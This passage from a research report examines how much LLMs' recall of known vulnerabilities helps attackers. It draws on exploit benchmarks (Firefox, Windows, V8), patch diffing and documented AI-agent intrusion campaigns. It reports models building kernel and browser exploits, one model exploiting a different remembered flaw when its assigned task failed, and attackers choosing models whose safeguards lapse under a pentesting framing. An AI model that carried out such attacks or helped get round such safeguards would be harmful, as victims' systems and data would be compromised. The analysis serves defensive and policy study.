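| Qwen3-30B | 3 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The two Qwen models solved none of the CVE tasks with the simple agent and several with TermiAgent. GPT-5 solved fewer than half as many with TermiAgent as with the simple agent. The archive is unlikely to have caused so large a drop. TermiAgent's fixed division of planning from execution may hinder a model that could plan well by itself, or GPT-5 may have refused some steps. The simple agent was also built for this benchmark. Still, this comparison and the known-CVE challenge both suggest that a working exploit mainly helps weaker models, because it replaces a skill that strong models already have. In that challenge, DeepSeek-V3.2 reliably captured the flag only in the agent with the stored proof of concept, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in another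 agent.

Retrieved documents are different, because the model has to turn them into an attack. In the xOffense experiment, the original Qwen3-32B did much worse than the further-trained version and gained fewer points from retrieval. On WestWild, retrieval at least tripled the original model's score, from at most 0.08 (implied by the published differences) to 0.25, while the further-trained model rose from between 0.63 and 0.71 to a perfect score. Phung and colleagues conclude that a model without specialised training can't make full use of what it retrieves.

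Weak models do much better when they only have to read a single record. In the true-or-false test by Bhusal and colleagues, Llama3-8B did almost as well as ChatGPT-4 when both had the CVE records. A small model that looks up a record can therefore describe a flaw almost as well as a large one, and with a tested exploit it can also carry out the attack almost as well. A general hacking manual helps less, because the model has to work out which part applies.

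### When the retrieved text describes another flaw

Lookup helps only if the agent finds the right text or notices that it hasn't. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* reports a test of three open models, with 3, 24 and 27 billion parameters, that were given the wrong text. The researchers asked each model how an attacker could exploit each of 500 severe CVEs, but supplied the official description of a different CVE. This imitated errors they had seen in ChatGPT's web search, which mixed up CVEs with the same final digits.

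They then estimated how much each answer drew on the supplied text. A model represents each word or word fragment as a vector. The researchers counted a word in the answer as coming from the text if they could build its vector by combining vectors from the question and the text, but not from the question alone. They used vectors from the model's first layer, which mostly encode which word they stand for, so the measure is probably close to counting the words the answer shares with the text but not with the question.

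By this measure, the models relied on the wrong descriptions about as much as they had on the right ones, for both old and new CVEs. If they had remembered the older flaws well, they should have disregarded the wrong descriptions at least some of the time.

The paper gives the example of CVE-2024-5756, a flaw in a WordPress email plugin that lets outsiders extract data from the site's database. With the correct description, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model explained the flaw accurately and gave the right range of versions. With the wrong description, it described a flaw in an unrelated WordPress plugin. With no description, it confidently described a flaw in VMware ESXi, a program for running virtual machines. The model therefore had no correct memory of the flaw for the wrong description to displace.

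*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* concludes that models don't inherently distinguish one CVE from another. The experiment supports this for typical CVEs and the fairly small models tested. It doesn't show what a larger model would do if given Log4Shell's CVE number with a description of a different flaw.

The test was harder than a real attack in one respect: the question contained only a CVE number, so a model that couldn't recall that CVE had no way to tell that the text was wrong. In a real attack, the agent has usually identified the target software. If it is attacking an Apache server and retrieves a description of a WordPress plugin, a simple check of the product name would catch the mismatch. That check wouldn't catch a description of a different flaw in the same product, which is what a similarity search is most likely to return.

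### Version ranges and backported fixes

Some mistakes happen whether the agent remembers a flaw or looks it up, because the trouble is in comparing the record with the server.

Version ranges are easy to misread. The record for the WordPress plugin flaw lists all versions up to and including 5.7.23 as affected. Version 5.7.9 is older than 5.7.23 and therefore vulnerable, but a program that compares the numbers as text will put 5.7.9 later, because 9 comes after 2. A model can make the same mistake even when it has the correct record.

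Many products also have several release series in use at once, each with its own fix. CVE-2017-5638, the flaw exploited in the Equifax breach, affects Struts 2.3 releases before 2.3.32 and Struts 2.5 releases before 2.5.10.1. Someone who remembers only that 2.3.32 fixed it would assume that 2.5.10 is safe because the number is higher, but 2.5.10 is vulnerable. Recall is more likely to go wrong here because a model may recall only half of the affected range. Lookup at least gives the model the whole range.

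Backported fixes are a worse problem, because the vulnerability record and the version comparison can both be right and the conclusion still wrong. When a Linux distributor adds a fix to an old release so that customers can avoid a new version that might behave differently, the version in the banner stays the same. Nmap's sample scan found Apache 2.2.3 on CentOS. CentOS rebuilt its software from Red Hat's, and Red Hat routinely backports fixes, so a server could have years of security updates installed and still report version 2.2.3. A database that uses the original version number will list every flaw that Apache's developers have fixed since then, and a model answering from memory will probably name a few of the same flaws. Many of these flaws may already be fixed on the server.

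The distributor's advisories list the exact package build that contains each fix, so anyone who knows the installed build can check whether it has the fix. But a banner rarely includes the build number, so an outsider usually can't see it, although an administrator who can log in to the machine can read it in seconds.

The benchmarks in this section can't show how often backported fixes mislead agents, because their designers install software that is still vulnerable. On the known-CVE challenge, an agent that saw "Apache 2.4.50" was always right to assume the server was vulnerable. A fairer test would pair each vulnerable server with a patched one that shows the same banner, and record how long the agent keeps attacking the patched one.

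## Building exploits from patches, where memory of the flaw is not needed

When a developer fixes a flaw, the changed code shows where the flaw was. An attacker who gives a model the old and new versions of a program supplies most of what the model would otherwise have to remember. The attacker can do this on the day the fix comes out, months before any model trains on it. In 2026, Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested how well models build exploits from patches. The best model in these tests turned about four in ten patches for browser engines and the Windows kernel into working exploits.

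### How a patch gives away the flaw

Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for pictures up to 4,096 pixels wide, and an update adds one line that rejects any file declaring a greater width. An attacker who compares the two versions can infer from the new line that the old version probably copied as many pixels as the file declared, so a file declaring 5,000 would write 904 pixels past the end of the memory set aside. The attacker makes such a file, and it crashes the old version but not the new one, which is enough for a proof of concept. An exploit takes more work because the attacker also has to control what the extra pixels overwrite.

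Security researchers call this method patch diffing. For open-source software, anyone can read the changed lines. For closed-source software such as Windows, the attacker has only the compiled files and needs a decompiler, a program that reconstructs approximate source code without most of the original names and structure. An update usually changes many functions for unrelated reasons, so the attacker also has to find the change that fixes the flaw.

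Patch diffing used to be slow and specialised. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Lbath and colleagues found a much shorter median of one to two days, but they left out flaws with no public exploit code.

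Experiments that give the model the patch mostly measure s in the earlier formula, the chance that the model completes an attack once it knows what the flaw is.

### Eighteen Firefox patches

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested six Claude models on 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine in Mozilla's Firefox, the part of the browser that runs code in web pages. For each patch, they gave the models the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. They withheld the advisory and the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix, since such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. The models had no internet access and got three attempts at each flaw.

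The models first had to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, managed this for 14 of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 for 11 and the older Opus 4.5 for two. Mythos Preview's first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took 40 minutes or less. In 50 attempts at each flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one.

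Next, the models had to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of their choosing, and prove it worked by reading a secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

Each flaw was timed separately, and these times are for the fastest successful attempt at each. The 12 hours therefore appears to be the time for the slowest of the eight exploits, assuming the attacker runs everything in parallel. Someone working on one flaw at a time would need much longer.

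Mozilla puts fixes in a public code repository before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues estimate that an attacker watching the repository could have had the first exploit about 18 days before the patched Firefox came out. However, the test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the further defences of a real browser. An attacker would usually need a second flaw to get from the browser to the rest of the machine.

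### Twenty-one Windows patches

For Windows, the models got the compiled files from before and after each patch, a decompiled copy of the old version, a list of the differences between functions, and Microsoft's short public advisory. They could test their programs on a live copy of Windows Server 2025. All 21 flaws were in the kernel and let an ordinary user take full control of the machine.

Mythos Preview crashed the kernel through 18 of the flaws, the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. Opus 4.8 managed 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 managed 13 each. Mythos Preview also built eight full exploits. No other model built any, although Opus 4.8 found several of the necessary pieces and failed to combine them.

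The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. That price is an average over a batch. An attacker who needed an exploit for one particular flaw would have had only about a 38% chance of getting it, and would also need to be running code on the machine already.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now do this with "no specialized expertise", but their study doesn't test that. Anthropic's security researchers built the test machines, prepared the decompiled code and picked a type of flaw for which a program can easily check whether an attack worked. A beginner would have to do some of this alone or get a model to do it.

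None of the models can have remembered the Windows flaws, because Microsoft disclosed them in January and February 2026, after every tested model's knowledge cutoff. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says the same about the Firefox flaws. Xiao and colleagues don't, but it is very probably true. The Firefox fixes shipped on 24 February and 24 March, mostly after a few weeks in the public repository. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among the Claude models tested, which included Mythos Preview.

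### Forty-one flaws in Chrome's engine

The Carnegie Mellon test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), used older flaws, so memory could have helped. It gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the source code, a short description and the patch. Some of the patches still contained the developers' tests, which made the early steps easier than in the Firefox experiment. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 actions each.

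Lee and Brumley score 16 separate capabilities, which they group into five steps:

1. Run the lines of code that the patch changed.
2. Make the old version crash or behave differently from the fixed one.
3. Gain some control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's objects.
4. Get at memory outside the sandbox.
5. Take over the program and run the attacker's own code.

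Every model completed the first step on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The table shows how many flaws each model took further in at least one of its three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
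| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

GPT-5.5 did exploit one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley operated it through OpenAI's Codex program. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported two such successes for a model other than Mythos Preview on the benchmark's public leaderboard. They also counted 21 for Mythos Preview after adding runs in which the test program sent it occasional reminders. At $204 a run, Mythos Preview's 123 runs without reminders cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited.

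Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. But Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

### Newer models and newer flaws

Publicly available models improved very quickly after that. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported ExploitBench scores of 100% for its newest model, Astra, 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested Astra with its production safeguards off, and the released version refuses to write exploits. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra's score combines the capabilities it showed across five attempts at each flaw, so it isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 out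 of 41.

OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the perfect score, and Socket, a software-security company, describes a case from OpenAI's testing that supports this. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run its code. A model that remembers other flaws in the same old version can try those when it fails to build an exploit from the patch. Socket reasonably calls this weaker evidence that Astra can solve an unfamiliar problem, but the second flaw would have served an attacker just as well. This is one of the clearest reported cases of a model recalling a flaw unprompted and using it.

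Such substitutions may be common. In ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks through the intended flaw and on another 69 through a different one. They don't say how often it remembered the different flaw rather than finding it by itself.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, built "due to contamination concerns", with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Socket says these flaws became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra ran its own code in 39% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5.5%, or in 11.5% when it hit fewer of the test's limits.

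It is tempting to conclude that most of Astra's perfect score on the older flaws came from memory, but the two tests measure different things. Because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the newer figure must be an average over repeated attempts, whereas the older score gives credit for anything Astra managed in any of five. If Astra had the same 39% chance in every attempt at every flaw, five attempts would produce at least one success on

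$$1-(1-0.39)^5 \approx 92\%$$

of them. If it always succeeded on the same eight or so flaws, extra attempts would add nothing and the pooled figure would stay near 39%. The newer test also requires exploits to work in official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI notes that some of its 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing Astra's success rate per attempt on the original 41 flaws.

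The 39% is still good evidence that Astra can often exploit a V8 flaw it can't have read about. Results for Mythos Preview suggest the same. It fully exploited 44% of the V8 flaws, many of which had public write-ups. It also fully exploited 44% of the Firefox flaws and 38% of the Windows flaws, and almost certainly all of those were new to it. If remembering individual flaws helped a lot, the gap between V8 and the other two would probably have been wider. The Linux kernel study found no clear gap either. However, V8 may be the hardest of the three targets, and memory could have made up for the extra difficulty.

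### Remembering a technique

Lee and Brumley distinguish between recalling an exploit and recalling the techniques that work on a class of flaws. An exploit for one V8 flaw is useless against another, but exploits for JavaScript engines tend to use the same techniques, such as one that reveals an object's address in memory and another that makes the engine treat bytes chosen by the attacker as an object. Researchers have described these techniques many times, and a model that has learned them from old write-ups can apply them to a newly disclosed flaw.

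Lee and Brumley conclude from the transcripts that the models mostly relied on standard exploitation techniques. In the runs that reliably got as far as controlling memory inside the sandbox, the model read the patch, identified the rule that the old code broke and used those techniques to exploit the flaw. They didn't see models reproduce a published exploit word for word in these runs.

Their other arguments against memorisation are weaker. The test moves objects to new places in memory each round, so a model can't pass by copying an address from a write-up, and it rejected 429 submissions that used fixed addresses. But a well-made published exploit works out the addresses as it runs, and a model that remembered one could probably adapt it and pass. The instructions also tell models that they have no prior knowledge of any flaw and should ignore anything they think they know about a CVE,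 which may discourage recall but can't prevent it. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

The best evidence comes from flaws with little to memorise. For CVE-2023-6702, the public exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee recognised the method because he and the author of an earlier exploit had discussed it privately and rejected it as too complicated. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying that nothing about the technique was public. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports a second case, CVE-2024-0519, which Mythos Preview reproduced after human researchers had failed to for more than a year, according to Lee. An expert picked out these individual successes, and other researchers may not be able to check them, because Cheng and colleagues promise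 public transcripts only for the publicly available models.

In another example, from the security firm Calif, Claude took hours to exploit the engine of Ladybird, a new browser that Calif says Claude "had never seen anyone hack". Calif explains that a model needs earlier work on the type of problem, but not on the particular target. Engines that run the same language and must be fast end up with similar internal structures, so the standard tricks worked on Ladybird at the first try. Claude is unlikely to have recalled a specific exploit if none existed, but the result also shows how much the attack depended on Ladybird resembling its competitors. An engine with a deliberately unusual design would better test whether a model can manage without familiar techniques.

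Knowledge of the techniques isn't enough, though. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were presumably trained on much the same write-ups as Mythos Preview, and both could often control memory inside the sandbox. They hardly ever got further, even with the patch and plenty of actions left. Mythos Preview's advantage probably comes mostly from carrying out a long plan correctly, which neither better recall of CVEs nor a vulnerability database would provide.

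### Starting from a patch or from a server

A strong model that has the patch seems to gain little from remembering the flaw. If so, the training cutoff is a poor safeguard, because exploitation techniques go out of date much more slowly than lists of flaws. Removing CVE records from the training data wouldn't help much either, unless developers also removed the general literature on exploitation, which defenders use too.

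However, browsers and kernels are unusual targets. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine (*Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, 2026) that the results wouldn't necessarily carry over to web applications, such as the Struts site in the Equifax copy. Exploits for web applications usually take fewer steps, essentially just one according to Lee and Brumley. Reading the patch may therefore work even better for web applications, but neither experiment included any.

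A patch is also useful only to an attacker who has already chosen a flaw. Choosing the flaw first makes sense for Firefox or Windows, because millions of machines run nearly the same version and the attacker can build the exploit before looking for victims. An attacker who starts from one company's server has to fingerprint its software and work out which patch it lacks before comparing the patched and unpatched code. A model with a good memory can immediately suggest some candidate flaws if they are old and well known. For newer ones, it needs a search or a list of recent advisories to find a patch to read.

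## What observed attacks show

In most of the AI-assisted attacks investigators have described in detail since late 2025, the attackers' models worked from a patch, a downloaded exploit or an existing tool. None of the public accounts clearly shows a model using a known flaw it remembered to break in. This is limited evidence against recall, because recall doesn't leave the files and search queries that would reveal a lookup.

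### An agent that searched for its exploits

Researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an unusually detailed record of a model choosing its own targets. An attacker using the names knaithe and KnYuan ran an open-source agent called Hermes, mostly with a DeepSeek model. The agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed its session logs, exploit scripts and target lists on the open internet.

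The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes a session from May. The agent downloaded a public exploit for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw in Langflow, which is a program for building AI agents. It then found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. One was running a vulnerable version. But the exploit needed either an automatic-login setting or a public workflow, and that server had neither.

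The agent gave up on Langflow, surveyed ten families of products, searched GitHub for recent exploits and settled on a pair of flaws in the automation program n8n. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. The attack also needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in. Those three servers didn't have one, and neither did the more than 50 others the agent tried, so it didn't break into any of them.

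The agent looked up its exploits. It read the version numbers correctly but failed at judging whether each installation was affected, and remembering the flaws perfectly wouldn't have helped. Some of the ten product families may have come from its memory, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

The attacker had more success with manual attacks. Unit 42 reported that the attacker stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, CVE-2026-3055, and ran commands on 11 servers running the notebook program Marimo. Elsewhere, Unit 42 said it could confirm only three successfully exploited targets in the whole operation, a discrepancy The Hacker News points out. A model may have helped write these exploits too. The exploit-development folders contained signs of OpenAI's Codex program, but no chat logs survived.

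### PaperCut: flaws too new to remember

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut disclosed two flaws in its print-management software, CVE-2026-81578 and CVE-2026-82078, which attackers were already exploiting. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that another campaign began four days after the disclosure. The security company GreyNoise linked that campaign to at least 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

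The attacker first built a private lab with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut and a server that manages Windows accounts, and developed the exploit there. The attacker got target lists from Netlas, an internet-scanning service. Hundreds of agents then carried out the attacks, using the Codex program with a DeepSeek model. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports, citing GreyNoise, that it took under four hours to go from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server, and two more hours to gain full control of a Windows domain.

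The DeepSeek model almost certainly couldn't have recalled either flaw from memory, since both had become public only days earlier. But it could have used published accounts of the attack. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, an October analysis of the attacker's exposed server, mentions that two security firms had documented the attack chain early on.

The same server held a second way into PaperCut, through an interface that lets other programs control it. This method worked where administrators had left access too open, and *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* describes it as separate from the first attack chain. A model might have known about the interface from PaperCut's public documentation, or found it by examining the copy in the lab. The attacker's notes might show which. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files in which the agents recorded finished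 work, obstacles and next steps, along with interruptions by the user.

GreyNoise also recorded 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds. That speed is weak evidence of what the model knew, because an ordinary script can run a finished exploit against a list of addresses just as fast. The agents were much less successful at the harder work that followed, and got full control of a Windows domain at only 12 of the 395 organisations.

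### Reading patches automatically

Google's threat-intelligence group reported in November that it had found attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quoted the group as saying it had not yet seen fully autonomous pipelines used on real targets.

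Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a framework found on an exposed server. The framework connects to several language models, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw that the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data, and judging by the victims, the attacker seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

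It is unclear how well exploit_agent works. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google hasn't established that any exploit from the framework led to the data theft, and that Google sells security products. The server also held password-guessing scripts, which could account for some of the thefts. A comment in the configuration file calls the framework a "pilot". However, the Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first example her group had identified of models automating everything from finding the flaw to gaining unauthorised access, though she may have been describing what the attacker built the framework to do.

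Recall of individual flaws can play only a small part in this design. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports Google's explanation that models do especially well on patched flaws because an attacker can direct them to a narrow set of sources: versions of the code, release notes, security research and proof-of-concept code. The model probably still draws on general attack techniques from its training, as in the laboratory experiments with browser and Windows patches.

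Many of the exploits people produce with language models don't work. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of non-functional proofs of concept appeared online. Google thinks language models probably wrote them. Their number doesn't give a failure rate, because people with working exploits have good reasons not to post them. A model that had no memory of the flaws and no chance to test its code would probably produce plausible but broken exploits like these. The fakes also make it harder for attackers to look up working exploits, because an agent that downloads them from GitHub, as knaithe's did, now has to sort through the fakes.

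### Ready-made kits

Many attackers use agents that other people built. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free penetration-testing framework. Its developer published it on GitHub in July and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies are still circulating. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers have used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, stealing personal information on about 67,000 people.

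ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, most often from DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI says users choose Flash because the models are capable for their low price and have no visible safeguards when the user describes the work as penetration testing. Attackers who mainly wanted a model that remembers obscure CVEs would probably pay for a larger one, although larger models may also refuse more often.

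According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at exploiting overlooked systems such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and legacy services. A portal that one company built for its own suppliers usually has no CVE entry to recall or look up, but old, famous flaws survive in legacy services. The public accounts of the alert don't give the number of break-ins of each kind.

Google found that attackers had similar kits, including CAIRN, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* quotes Google as saying that they all find and exploit "low-complexity vulnerabilities", have a model write "single-use payloads on-demand", and adjust to the results. If a model writes a working payload for an old flaw without searching, it may well be recalling a published one. Google doesn't say how often this happens.

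Other kits rely on conventional security tools. HexStrike AI's agents operate more than 150 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*. In such a kit, a scanner can identify the flaw and Metasploit can supply the exploit, so the model mainly has to choose tools and read their output.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 seems to have worked partly in this way. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding program, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations that September, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Particle.news' *Anthropic Says It Disrupted AI-Run Espionage Campaign Targeting 30 Organizations* describes the campaign as relying largely on commodity tools, with few confirmed breaches. Claude also wrote exploits. Critics asked Anthropic for technical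 indicators to support its claims about automation and China. It would help to know which flaws Claude exploited and whether it searched for them or recalled them. Anthropic is better placed than most investigators to find out, because it runs the model.

### Old flaws that mostly failed

Recall is most plausible in a case where it helped the attacker little. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group of low-to-medium skill that used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries by trying commonly reused passwords on exposed login pages. Amazon's investigators did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls.

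Once inside the victims' networks, the attacker tried known flaws. The attacker's notes list CVE-2019-7192, CVE-2023-27532 and CVE-2024-40711, among others. The attempts largely failed because, according to the notes, the victim had patched the service, the necessary port was closed, or the flaw didn't affect that version of the operating system.

These three flaws are old enough that they were probably in the training data of a commercial model in early 2026. The attacker had AI services write plans with step-by-step exploitation instructions, and the model may well have named the CVEs from memory. But AWS doesn't say where the CVE numbers came from, and the attacker also ran the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, which could have supplied them. The plans also cited academic papers on AI hacking, which the model could have remembered, found online or received from the attacker.

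Amazon's investigators judged the AI-written commands technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits, fix failed ones or adapt when the network differed from the plan. Knowing the flaws therefore wasn't the main difficulty, wherever that knowledge came from. An agent that runs commands and reads the errors itself might have got further with the failed exploits, though not against a patched server.

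### How many flaws attackers use, and how old they are

Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). They counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The share is a minimum, since it includes only exploitation that someone noticed, and attackers had had little time to use flaws disclosed in August.

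The researchers suggest that n-days account for most of the increase, and their other figures roughly bear this out. They recorded an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026. If those are included in the totals, then

$$127-(12\times 8)=31 \quad\text{and}\quad 141-(8\times 11)=53$$

are the numbers of exploited n-days, or about 2.6 a month in 2025 and 6.6 a month in 2026. N-days would then make up four of the seven extra flaws a month. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, announcements and proof-of-concept code, all of which is reading rather than recall.

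The 141 flaws also seem to be almost entirely new. Multiplying 141 by 431 gives about 60,800, close to the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in those eight months, so the count probably covers only flaws disclosed in 2026. It wouldn't include an attack this year through the 2017 Struts flaw. Few, if any, of the 141 flaws would have been in the training data of the models attackers were using at the time.

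Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes another figure that sounds alarming. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, gives its mean time-to-exploit as minus 7 days and explains that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before a patch exists. A mean can't show what usually happens, though. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 40 days before the patch and six flaws 15 days after it. The mean is

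$$\frac{4\times(-40)+6\times 15}{10}=-7$$

even though most of the flaws were exploited two weeks after the patch. A negative mean shows that early zero-day attacks outweigh the later ones in the average, and no model can recall a zero-day. The figure also describes a period before most of the campaigns above, since Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations from 2025.

Neither figure shows how old the flaws used in a typical attack are, which is what matters for recall. The US agency CISA keeps a list of known exploited vulnerabilities with each flaw's CVE number, which roughly indicates its year. But the list has one entry per flaw, whether attackers used the flaw once or use it every day, so it doesn't show what share of attacks use old flaws. Sensors that count exploitation attempts by CVE would be a better source.

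Among the AI-assisted attacks described here, every named flaw that reportedly gave an attacker access or data dates from 2026: two in PaperCut, one in NetScaler and one in Marimo. The accounts attribute no break-in to the named flaws from 2025 or earlier. The sample is small and biased, because security companies have more reason to write about a flaw that customers must patch urgently than about another break-in through a years-old one.

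### What the records leave out

Suppose a company's web log shows a visitor loading a page at 14:02 and sending a well-known Struts exploit at 14:03. The log would contain the same request whether the visitor was an agent whose model remembered the exploit, an agent that found it on GitHub, or a script that someone wrote in 2017. Even quirks that match a published exploit wouldn't show that the agent had looked it up, because a model that had memorised the exploit could reproduce them too.

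A downloaded exploit on the attacker's server is good evidence that the model looked the flaw up, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model recalled it. Some AI companies run web search on their own machines, so a search may leave nothing on the attacker's disk. Attackers also write down what they want their agents to know. Google found an exposed server with files named KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, and Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* mentions specialised vulnerability datasets in its account of Chinese and North Korean groups. A model with such a file in its input can name a flaw instantly without remembering it.

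The company that runs a model may have records of the prompts, replies and any searches. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws partly on what the group sees in Google's Gemini models. But a company can't see how an attacker uses an open model on private hardware. A model's explanation of where it got a fact isn't reliable evidence.

Investigators would need a complete session log to show recall in a real attack. The log would have to include everything the attacker gave the model and show the agent going from a fingerprint to an old flaw and a working exploit without consulting anything. Such a log may already exist. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* reports that the security firm OpenAnalysis recovered more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions from a staging server used in real break-ins. Researchers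 could count how often the agent in those sessions named a flaw before searching for one.

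## How much time and skill recall saves an attacker

If an attacker already runs a scanner, a model that recalls a flaw probably saves them minutes of looking it up in an attack that takes hours. A beginner may gain more, because the model can suggest the next step when they don't know what to search for. Trials with human attackers have found mostly small gains from chatbots, but newer agents can carry out some of the same attacks alone. None of these tests separates recall from the other kinds of help a model gives.

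### Uplift over what?

How much time and skill recall saves depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. A novice with a search engine has to learn why version numbers matter before looking one up. An expert with a scanner gets a list of candidate flaws automatically, and an agent with a vulnerability database gets such a list in seconds.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets people carry out attacks that were beyond their skill, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster or on a larger scale. Recall gives capability uplift only to people who couldn't have found the flaw otherwise.

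The possible time saving has a simple limit. Suppose an attack takes time T with the baseline method, and the attacker spends a fraction f of that time getting from the fingerprint to a named flaw. If recall makes this step k times as fast, the attack takes

$$T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{k}\right)$$

and the fraction of time saved is f(1 − 1/k). Even if recall is instant and always right, it can't save more than f. The attack becomes at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, a limit that programmers know as Amdahl's law. If naming the flaw takes 5% of the time, the attack can speed up by a factor of only 1.05. If it takes half the time, the factor is 2.

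Nobody seems to have published a measured value of f. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) came close in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. They timed 62 Meta employees through the phases of a practice attack, including identifying a vulnerability, but pooled the phases in their published curves. The separate times would give at least a rough estimate of f.

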